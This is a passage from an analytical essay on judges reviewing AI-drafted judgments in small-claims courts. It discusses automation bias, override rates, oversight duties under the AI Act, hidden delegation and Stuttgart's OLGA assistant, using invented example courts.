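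The researchers then gave 66 law students similar files, with or without a language-model assistant. The assistant indicated whether a file met each requirement and highlighted the passages that supported its answer. Students with the assistant were 6 per cent more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9 per cent faster. The gains were largest where the reviewer had to search long documents. The study shows that people can check a model's work and end up with fewer mistakes, but the students had more time than court staff, so it probably does not show how the assistant would perform at four minutes a case.

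Other recent experiments had models decide cases instead of judges. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model applied precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed, whereas sympathy influenced the judges. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compares three models with 123 retired judges and finds that the models' sentences varied less. Newer models would probably do better still. These experiments answer Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's second question, about how machines compare with humans, but they don't show what judges do when they receive a draft written by a model.

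### From scores to drafts

The findings on incentives should carry over fairly well from scores to drafts. A judge who has too many cases or fears criticism has the same reasons to accept a drafted paragraph as to accept a score. Judges will also keep pursuing aims that the software does not take into account, such as leniency for the young.

The rates at which judges follow or override risk scores are a poor guide to how they will treat draft judgments. A judge who sees a risk score of five out of six still has to decide what to do and explain why, whereas a draft judgment already contains a decision and reasons. Rejecting the draft also takes more work than rejecting the score, because she has to write a new judgment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment outside the courts in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less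 likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

A draft also selects the facts, as a summary does, so a judge who reads it first may have no impression of her own to compare it with. Fluent explanations can make this worse. Worledge and colleagues cite studies in which free-form explanations made people rely more on wrong recommendations.

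In one respect, though, drafts are easier to supervise than scores, because a judge can check much of the text against its sources. Links like those in the Los Angeles assistant make these checks quick, but they help less with omissions, because a draft cannot link to a document it leaves out.

When a judge edits a machine's draft, it is unclear what counts as an override. Counting edits can mislead, because a judge who changes half the words but keeps the outcome would appear more independent than one who reverses the outcome by changing a single word.

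### The dispute over automation bias

Many lawyers fear that judges will trust AI too much. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) argues that judges and lawyers are especially prone to this because they may think AI superior when it seems fast and impartial. The paper cites court filings that contained citations invented by ChatGPT. These cases show that some professionals do not check what they sign, but they cannot show how common this is, because nobody publishes the false citations that were caught before filing.

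Evidence from other fields gives the fear more support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, though its size varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Judges are more accountable than people who label data in an online experiment, and they are used to rejecting the arguments of experts and lawyers. But they also have heavy caseloads, and reasoning alone cannot show which of these factors matters more.

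Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reply that the research on judges does not suggest over-reliance. Judges often override risk scores, and in Virginia the scores' influence declined over time, whereas it would have grown if judges had become more deferential. For the risk scores that researchers have studied, this is good evidence that judges do not simply follow the tool's recommendations. The Wisconsin and Utah trials, which found a shift of about six points, support the same conclusion.

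But the reply is limited, because the review excludes document generation and nearly all its evidence comes from the United States. The average effect could also be modest even if a few judges defer to the tool in every case. Frequent overrides do not rule out automation bias, which concerns what people do when the output is wrong. A judge prone to selective adherence may override the tool often and still accept the wrong recommendations that suit her.

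The fear that judges generally defer to machine advice looks exaggerated for risk scores. It is still reasonable for reasons drafted by AI, though nobody has properly tested it on judges. The AI Act's duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias is easier to justify for these drafts than the evidence on scores alone would suggest.

### What agreement and override rates measure

An override shows that the judge could depart from the advice and did, which is useful evidence of involvement. Agreement shows less, because a judge who agrees with the advice may not have relied on it. Experimental trials can distinguish agreement from reliance by comparing cases decided with and without the tool, but a court that gives the tool to every judge in every case has no cases without it to compare.

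How often judges follow or override an algorithm's advice doesn't show whether they catch its errors. In Wisconsin, agreement rose and the error rate stayed the same. Before elections, judges followed advice to detain more often, with little change in misconduct. In the study by Angelova and colleagues, judges frequently overrode the algorithm, but most did no better than chance. A court would therefore be wrong to report either rate, high or low, as proof of good oversight.

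Researchers can test whether judges catch mistakes by planting errors, or by using real files if reviewers first establish the right answers. Worledge and colleagues had at least three trained assistants review each file independently and used the majority's answer as the benchmark. The same method would work for testing sitting judges on draft judgments in small claims, with their normal four or five minutes for each file.

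## Where the three terms overlap and where they conflict

Judges in two courts can override their drafting programs equally often and still issue very different numbers of wrong decisions. In this invented example, courts A and B each have 20 judges and use a program to draft the judgments in 10,000 small claims a year. The judges check the drafts and sign them. The two programs come from different vendors.

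| | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong drafts | 400 | 100 |
| Wrong drafts that judges correct | 80 | 80 |
| Good drafts that judges wrongly change | 48 | 48 |
| Total overrides | 128 (1.28%) | 128 (1.28%) |
| Share of wrong drafts that judges catch | 20% | 80% |
| Wrong decisions at the end of the year | 368 | 68 |

An administrator who looks only at overrides cannot tell these courts apart. Checking whether the overrides were justified would not help, because 80 of the 128 were right in each court. Each court also made 32 fewer wrong decisions than the program would have made alone.

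The judges can't tell the courts apart either, because the difference lies in errors they don't notice. In each court, a judge handles 500 drafts a year and overrides about six, four of them correctly. She unknowingly approves another 16 wrong drafts in court A, but only one in court B.

The difference lies in the drafts that judges accepted. If reviewers picked 200 of these at random and decided the claims again from scratch, they could expect to find six or seven wrong decisions in court A and probably one or none in court B.

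With a shared log of corrections, a court could see what kind of mistake the program makes. Suppose 300 of court A's wrong drafts ignore a part-payment, and the judges catch 60 of them. Each judge catches about three a year, perhaps months apart, and would probably take them for isolated slips. In the log, the court would see 60 cases of the same fault. It could then find the other 240 by checking the accepted drafts in cases where the file contains a payment receipt.

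### The two courts under each term

Human involvement has to be assessed claim by claim. A judge who reads the debtor's letter and weighs it against the draft takes a real part in the decision, even if she overlooks a receipt. If she signs the next draft unread, she takes no real part in that one. The two cases cannot be told apart from the yearly totals. Even an acceptance rate of almost 99 per cent does not prove that a judge signed drafts unread, because 99 per cent of court B's drafts are right and a perfect judge there would accept 99 per cent of them. In court A, a perfect judge would accept only 96 per cent.

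Human oversight concerns the program's work in all 10,000 claims. Court A could have better oversight than court B despite its worse results, if it keeps a log, samples accepted drafts and presses the vendor to fix the part-payment fault. Court B may have better results because it bought a better program. If an update doubled the program's errors and nobody was sampling drafts, court B might not find out for years.

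The figures are almost no help in assessing human control. That would require knowing who chose the program, whether judges can decide a claim without seeing the draft, and what happens to judges who often reject drafts. Court A's judges might have chosen their mediocre program themselves, while a ministry might have imposed the better one on court B.

### What the terms share

All three terms include the power to override. The UK regulator's criteria for meaningful involvement include the authority to change the decision. Under the AI Act, overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output. To control the outcome, a judge must be able to reject a draft.

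A court that lets its judges reject any AI draft has some evidence of human involvement, oversight and control, but not enough to establish any of them. Involvement also requires the judge to consider whether the draft is right for the claim at hand. Oversight requires someone who would notice a recurring fault and could stop the program. Control requires that rejecting a draft be as easy as accepting it.

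Involvement, oversight and control also all require the judge to know the program. A judge who knows that it tends to miss part-payments can assess a draft better, report faults more usefully and has better grounds for taking responsibility for the result. One good training course could serve all three purposes.

Some texts define one term by another. The EDPS, for example, describes oversight as active involvement. Banks asks whether judges who review every output can provide oversight, although such review is involvement in individual decisions. Spoenle (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in proceedings relating to the so-called ‘Dieselgate’ scandal*, uses the "human-in-the-loop" principle to mean that a judge checks the results and makes the final decision. He also treats the ability to verify the program's information as part of "human control", so the same check falls under both terms.

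Using the three terms interchangeably does little harm in a speech or a newsletter, but in a compliance report it lets a court claim oversight of its AI when the evidence shows only that its judges read their files.

### Combinations that satisfy one term and fail another

| Combination | Example in a small-claims court | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Involved without control | The judge reads every file and weighs the draft against it. But a ministry chose the program, the draft opens automatically with the file, and she must justify every departure to the court president. | Power over whether to use the tool, and freedom from pressure over the outcome |
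| Overseen without involvement in the single case | The program issues judgments by itself. A team samples 200 a month, follows up complaints and can stop the program at any time. | A human who decides this debtor's claim |
| In control of the outcome without oversight of the system | The judge asks a chatbot for a draft when she feels like it and does as she pleases with the answer. Nobody records its mistakes. | Anyone who would notice that it keeps missing part-payments |

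The involved judge in the top row probably meets the UK regulator's criteria, if she really is free to depart from the draft. Her court still breaks the CEPEJ's guidelines on generative AI, because she can neither opt out nor disagree without giving reasons. According to an interview published by Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts, the option of using AI must likewise never become a duty to use it or to adopt its proposals.

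A program that issues judgments by itself might satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, but it conflicts with the Act's recital 61 and needs a legal basis under the GDPR. A judge who uses a general chatbot may comply with both the GDPR and a non-delegation rule. The AI Act's oversight duties might not apply to her court, because such a chatbot is not normally a high-risk system.

People can also oversee a system without controlling it. In 2020, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that it could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. A court committee that receives error logs but cannot have a program suspended would likewise oversee the program without controlling it.

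### Time for the case and time for the system

A judge who monitors the program has less time for her cases. If a judge needs 45 minutes to decide a small claim and write the judgment herself, but 12 minutes to check the program's draft, then the program cuts the time needed for 10,000 claims a year from 7,500 hours to 2,000, a saving of 5,500 hours.

The best-known precaution against over-reliance is for the judge to form her own view of the claim before she opens the draft. She might then need 30 minutes, which would reduce the saving from 5,500 hours to 2,500. A court that has promised its ministry the full 5,500 will be reluctant to let her do this.

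Monitoring takes much less time. Deciding 200 accepted claims afresh would take 150 hours, or seven and a half hours per judge, which is less than a minute for each of her 500 drafts. Involvement and oversight therefore conflict only mildly if the court sets these hours aside before it uses the saved time for other work, but they conflict severely if judges have to fit the monitoring in between cases.

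In Tech Europe's *One third fewer judges*, the German district court president Guise-Rübe predicts that the country could need a third fewer judges by 2035, because apps will settle many disputes before they reach a court. Governments may well cut posts before those disputes stop reaching the courts, which would leave the remaining judges less time both to read files and to monitor the AI program.

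### Errors that surface after the judgment

In court A, 240 debtors lose money because the program did not count a part-payment and the judge did not notice. The pattern may take most of a year to show up in the log, and by then most of the debtors will have missed the deadline for an appeal.

The overseer's power to "reverse" an output under Article 14 is straightforward until the judge signs the judgment, but after that it depends on procedural law. Legal systems generally treat a judgment as final once the time for appeal has run out, so both sides can then rely on the outcome. A court that finds a fault in its software therefore cannot recall its judgments the way a bank can recalculate every customer's score overnight.

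The judge's involvement makes the problem worse. Because she took part in each case, the law treats the 240 judgments as separate human decisions that happen to contain similar mistakes, so no overseer can correct them together without interfering in closed cases.

There are good arguments for and against reopening the 240 judgments. The claimants received money that the debtors had already paid, and the court's own software was at fault. But courts do not reopen every old judgment in which a judge overlooked a receipt, and it would be odd if a debtor had better rights because a program had overlooked it first. The best reason for treating her differently is the practical one that the court can find the 240 with a search, whereas nobody knows which old judgments contain a similar mistake made by a judge alone.

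A legislature could deal with this before the program starts by requiring the court to write to everyone whom a systematic fault may have affected and give them a few months to ask for a correction. The oversight body would identify the files, but only a judge would decide each request and who owes what. For pending claims, the oversight body could warn all judges about the fault, as long as it does not tell them how to decide.

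### A judge as the excuse for a weaker program

Suppose a parliament would let a program decide small claims alone only if at most 1 per cent of its decisions were wrong. Court B's program would qualify and court A's would not. A ministry could still buy court A's program as decision support, on the ground that a judge checks every draft. The parties would then get 368 wrong decisions a year, whereas court B's program would make 100 without a judge.

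People who lose in court A because of a wrong draft also do not get the GDPR's special safeguards for automated decisions, because a judge took a real part in deciding their cases.

The judges are still useful, because without them court A would have issued 400 wrong decisions using the same program. The harm comes from the ministry's choice of program, which the ministry could defend only by pointing to the judges. A simple precaution would be to publish the program's error rates with and without human correction side by side.

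### Hidden delegation

Buocz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Court*, feared that judges might give up their power to software without noticing, before anyone had decided that they should. Appointing an AI as a judge would cause a public debate, but AI will probably enter the courts gradually, as an assistant. Buocz calls this unnoticed loss of power "hidden relinquishment" and objects that a judge receives her authority through a democratic appointment and may not pass it on.

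He illustrates the problem with the legal scholar Clemens Jabloner's metaphor of a warehouse full of screws. A human worker arranges the screws by size. A machine puts each one wherever it can fetch it fastest, and keeps rearranging them. The machine is quicker, but a person looking at the shelves sees only chaos. Similarly, a judge can ask a librarian why a precedent is missing from a list and discuss the answer, which is harder with a search program that ranks cases by patterns no person uses.

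Other critics go further and argue that assistance can do more harm than open delegation. They say people like having a judge in the loop because it seems a safe compromise between no AI and full automation, much as shoppers choose the mid-priced of three products. Over time, the judge checks less carefully, because attention drops when errors are rare and people lose skills they no longer practise. Eventually the program effectively decides. Meanwhile, lawmakers and buyers have demanded less of the program because they were counting on the judge. If they had delegated the decision openly, they would have needed a legal basis and would have tested the program more strictly.

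In both invented courts, assistance produces 32 fewer wrong decisions than open delegation with the same program. It would do worse if judges spoiled more good drafts than they corrected bad ones. If court A's judges wrongly changed 1 per cent of the good drafts instead of half a per cent, they would end up with 416 wrong decisions, 16 more than the program alone. Assistance could also do worse if the judge's presence led to the approval of a program that would never have been approved for use without a judge, as in the ministry's purchase.

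The claim about attention is convincing, although the evidence for it comes mainly from fields such as flying and driving. A judge in court B sees a wrong draft about once every ten weeks. It is hard to stay alert for something so rare, so a more accurate program can make the judge worse at checking it, and the 80 per cent catch rate in court B is probably too high. The claim about skills is weaker for experienced judges, who still decide larger cases themselves, than for new judges who start in small claims and may never have written such a judgment without a draft. The court could have these new judges decide some claims each month without the program.

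Hidden delegation is hard to confirm in practice. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using HART, a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the tool. As with judges and risk scores, they may sometimes have reached the same view themselves. The Wisconsin bail trial gives the argument little support, but it did not test drafts.

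A judge can stop checking a program that reasons well just as easily as one that reasons badly. The argument therefore does not depend on the further claim, made by some critics, that AI cannot reason as a judge does.

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that open delegation would bring stricter testing, because a government in a hurry could pass a lax law and buy a cheap program. Open delegation does have the advantage that parliament must debate it and the debtor knows a program is deciding. But in the EU it conflicts with recital 61, and anyone who accepts the dignity argument that Lefley and Zou draw from the right to a fair trial would object to it even if the software were better.

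Consent might answer part of that objection. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat suggests that courts try AI decisions in minor cases if all parties agree. Lat was about to contest a traffic ticket months after receiving it, and would have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot" instead. Consent works best when little is at stake and the person could easily wait for a human judge.

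### Dividing the work instead of sharing it

Critics of hidden delegation propose dividing the work by task. The program would take over whole tasks that never needed a judge, such as registering claims, transcribing hearings and anonymising judgments, and the judge would do the rest without it. For tasks the two would otherwise share, such as drafting, the critics say lawmakers should decide openly whether the judge or the program does the work.

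Buocz also concludes that separating the AI from the judge prevents hidden relinquishment better than having them cooperate. He compares three roles for an AI, each more separate from the judge than the last: a librarian, an Advocate General who advises the court, and an official with limited judicial powers.

Suppose the debtor disputes 3,000 of the 10,000 small claims. A law could let the program decide the 7,000 undisputed claims and have judges decide the disputed ones without drafts. At 45 minutes each, the disputed claims would take 2,250 hours, slightly more than the 2,000 hours judges now spend checking drafts. Everyone who disputes a claim would get a judge who decides it from the beginning.

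The hard part is separating disputed claims from undisputed ones. A debtor may write "I sent her half in June" without ticking the box that says she disputes the debt. If the program treats the claim as undisputed, no judge will see it. The EDPS warns against assuming that automated systems will recognise unusual cases and hand them over. It would be safer to send a claim to a judge whenever the debtor replies at all. But some debtors who never reply have a good defence, and the audit of default judgments in Los Angeles shows that courts can miss serious errors in such cases.

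The tasks also do not stay as separate as the proposal assumes. If the program leaves the word "not" out of the transcript of a witness's answer, the judge may decide the case on the wrong facts, even if she makes the decision without AI. Dividing the tasks removes the temptation to sign a draft unread, but people still have to check the program's output that the judge receives.

### Assisted judging in Stuttgart

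The Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart offers perhaps the best practical case for assisted judging. Car owners sued manufacturers over diesel cars whose software allegedly reduced emissions only during official tests. In 2023, more than 13,000 of these cases were pending there. Many were nearly identical, but the documents could exceed 180 pages, and judges had to search them for the engine type, the emissions standard and whether the manufacturer had recalled the car.

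The court worked with IBM and the state's justice ministry to develop an assistant called OLGA, which finds these details and groups similar cases. Judges took part in the design from the beginning. They choose which details OLGA looks for and how it groups the cases, and they can click through to where in the file it found each detail. If OLGA finds contradictory information, a judge decides how to proceed. OLGA can also insert prices, dates and mileages into decision templates that the judges have prepared.

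According to Spoenle, the court received more than 28,000 appeals in total, and fewer than 5,000 remained in the autumn of 2025. OLGA probably helped, but it was not the only reason for the drop. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had clarified the law in June 2023, and new diesel claims later declined. Spoenle gives no error rates, so we can tell from the Stuttgart figures that the court became faster, but not whether its decisions remained as good.

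The 2023 ruling also tested the judges' control over the tool. The ruling allowed buyers compensation of 5 to 15 per cent of the purchase price even if the manufacturer had not intended to deceive them, but the car's remaining value and the use they had already had from it could cancel this out. Suppose a buyer paid €30,000 for a car that is still worth €14,000, and the court values her use of it at €18,000. The two amounts total €32,000, more than she paid, so she has no remaining loss. The judges worked out what information OLGA now needed and had it extended to find and calculate these amounts.

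This gives some reassurance about Crootof's (2019) argument, in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, that translating law into code can make it harder for the law to develop. In Stuttgart, the code followed a change in the law, but that change began when a regional court in Ravensburg referred questions about one buyer's claim to the CJEU. If every court had dealt with such claims from templates, a judge might never have stopped to ask those questions.

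Spoenle's claim that OLGA does not interfere in decisions goes too far. German courts can reject a hopeless appeal without a hearing, and OLGA identifies cases that may qualify because the buyer has no loss left. If it reads the wrong mileage and the judge does not check, the buyer may lose the chance to be heard.

OLGA's success supports the critics of shared work as well as its defenders. OLGA mostly does a separate task, finding facts in long documents, and judges can check each result in seconds. Its success is much weaker evidence for a program that writes the reasons for a judgment. Zoltán Turbék, an independent expert on AI governance, accepts AI in courts but wants them to begin with lower-risk administrative work, and he insists that the reasons for every decision be the judge's own intellectual product. The Stuttgart judges, who wrote the templates themselves, could largely meet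 that condition, but the judges in courts A and B could not meet it by checking a draft for 12 minutes.

### The worst of both worlds

Crootof, Kaminski and Price explain in *Humans in the Loop* why adding a human can make a system worse. Combining people and machines can just as easily produce the "worst of both worlds" as the best. In that case, people slow the machine down and make its results less consistent, while its speed and rigidity prevent them from considering the circumstances of a case. Lawmakers often start with a list of what each does better and assume that the combination will have the strengths of both.

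All of this can happen in small claims. A debtor waits weeks for a judge to sign a draft that the program produced in seconds. Twenty judges treat the same kind of draft differently. Court A's judges approve 320 wrong drafts and add 48 mistakes of their own.

Some failures come from the way people and machines interact. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators responding to mechanical faults and a misleading instrument took steps that uncovered the reactor core. The instrument showed an open valve as closed, and none showed whether water still covered the core. After two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators then found a design flaw in the automated flight controls and failings within the company. Similarly, a court that blames a judge for missing a part-payment should check whether her screen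 showed the payment record.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price want lawmakers to specify what the human is there to do and then regulate the person and the machine as one system. The possible roles they list include correcting errors, justifying decisions, protecting the dignity of those affected, bearing responsibility and slowing the process down. They disagree among themselves about how far to trust humans and algorithms, and they do not conclude that people should leave the loop.

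These roles help explain why the three terms conflict. Oversight mainly requires someone to correct errors. Involvement also serves dignity and justification, because the parties want a person to consider their case and explain the result. Control matters most for responsibility. One judge may struggle to fill all these roles in 12 minutes.

The choice of role also changes how to assess the judges. In each invented court, they spend 2,000 hours a year on drafts and prevent 32 wrong decisions overall, or more than 60 hours per error prevented. If their job is to correct errors, the court could almost certainly use that time better, for instance by finding and fixing the program's most common fault. The number of errors prevented is the wrong measure if their job is to give each debtor a human hearing, but that job requires them to listen to the debtor.
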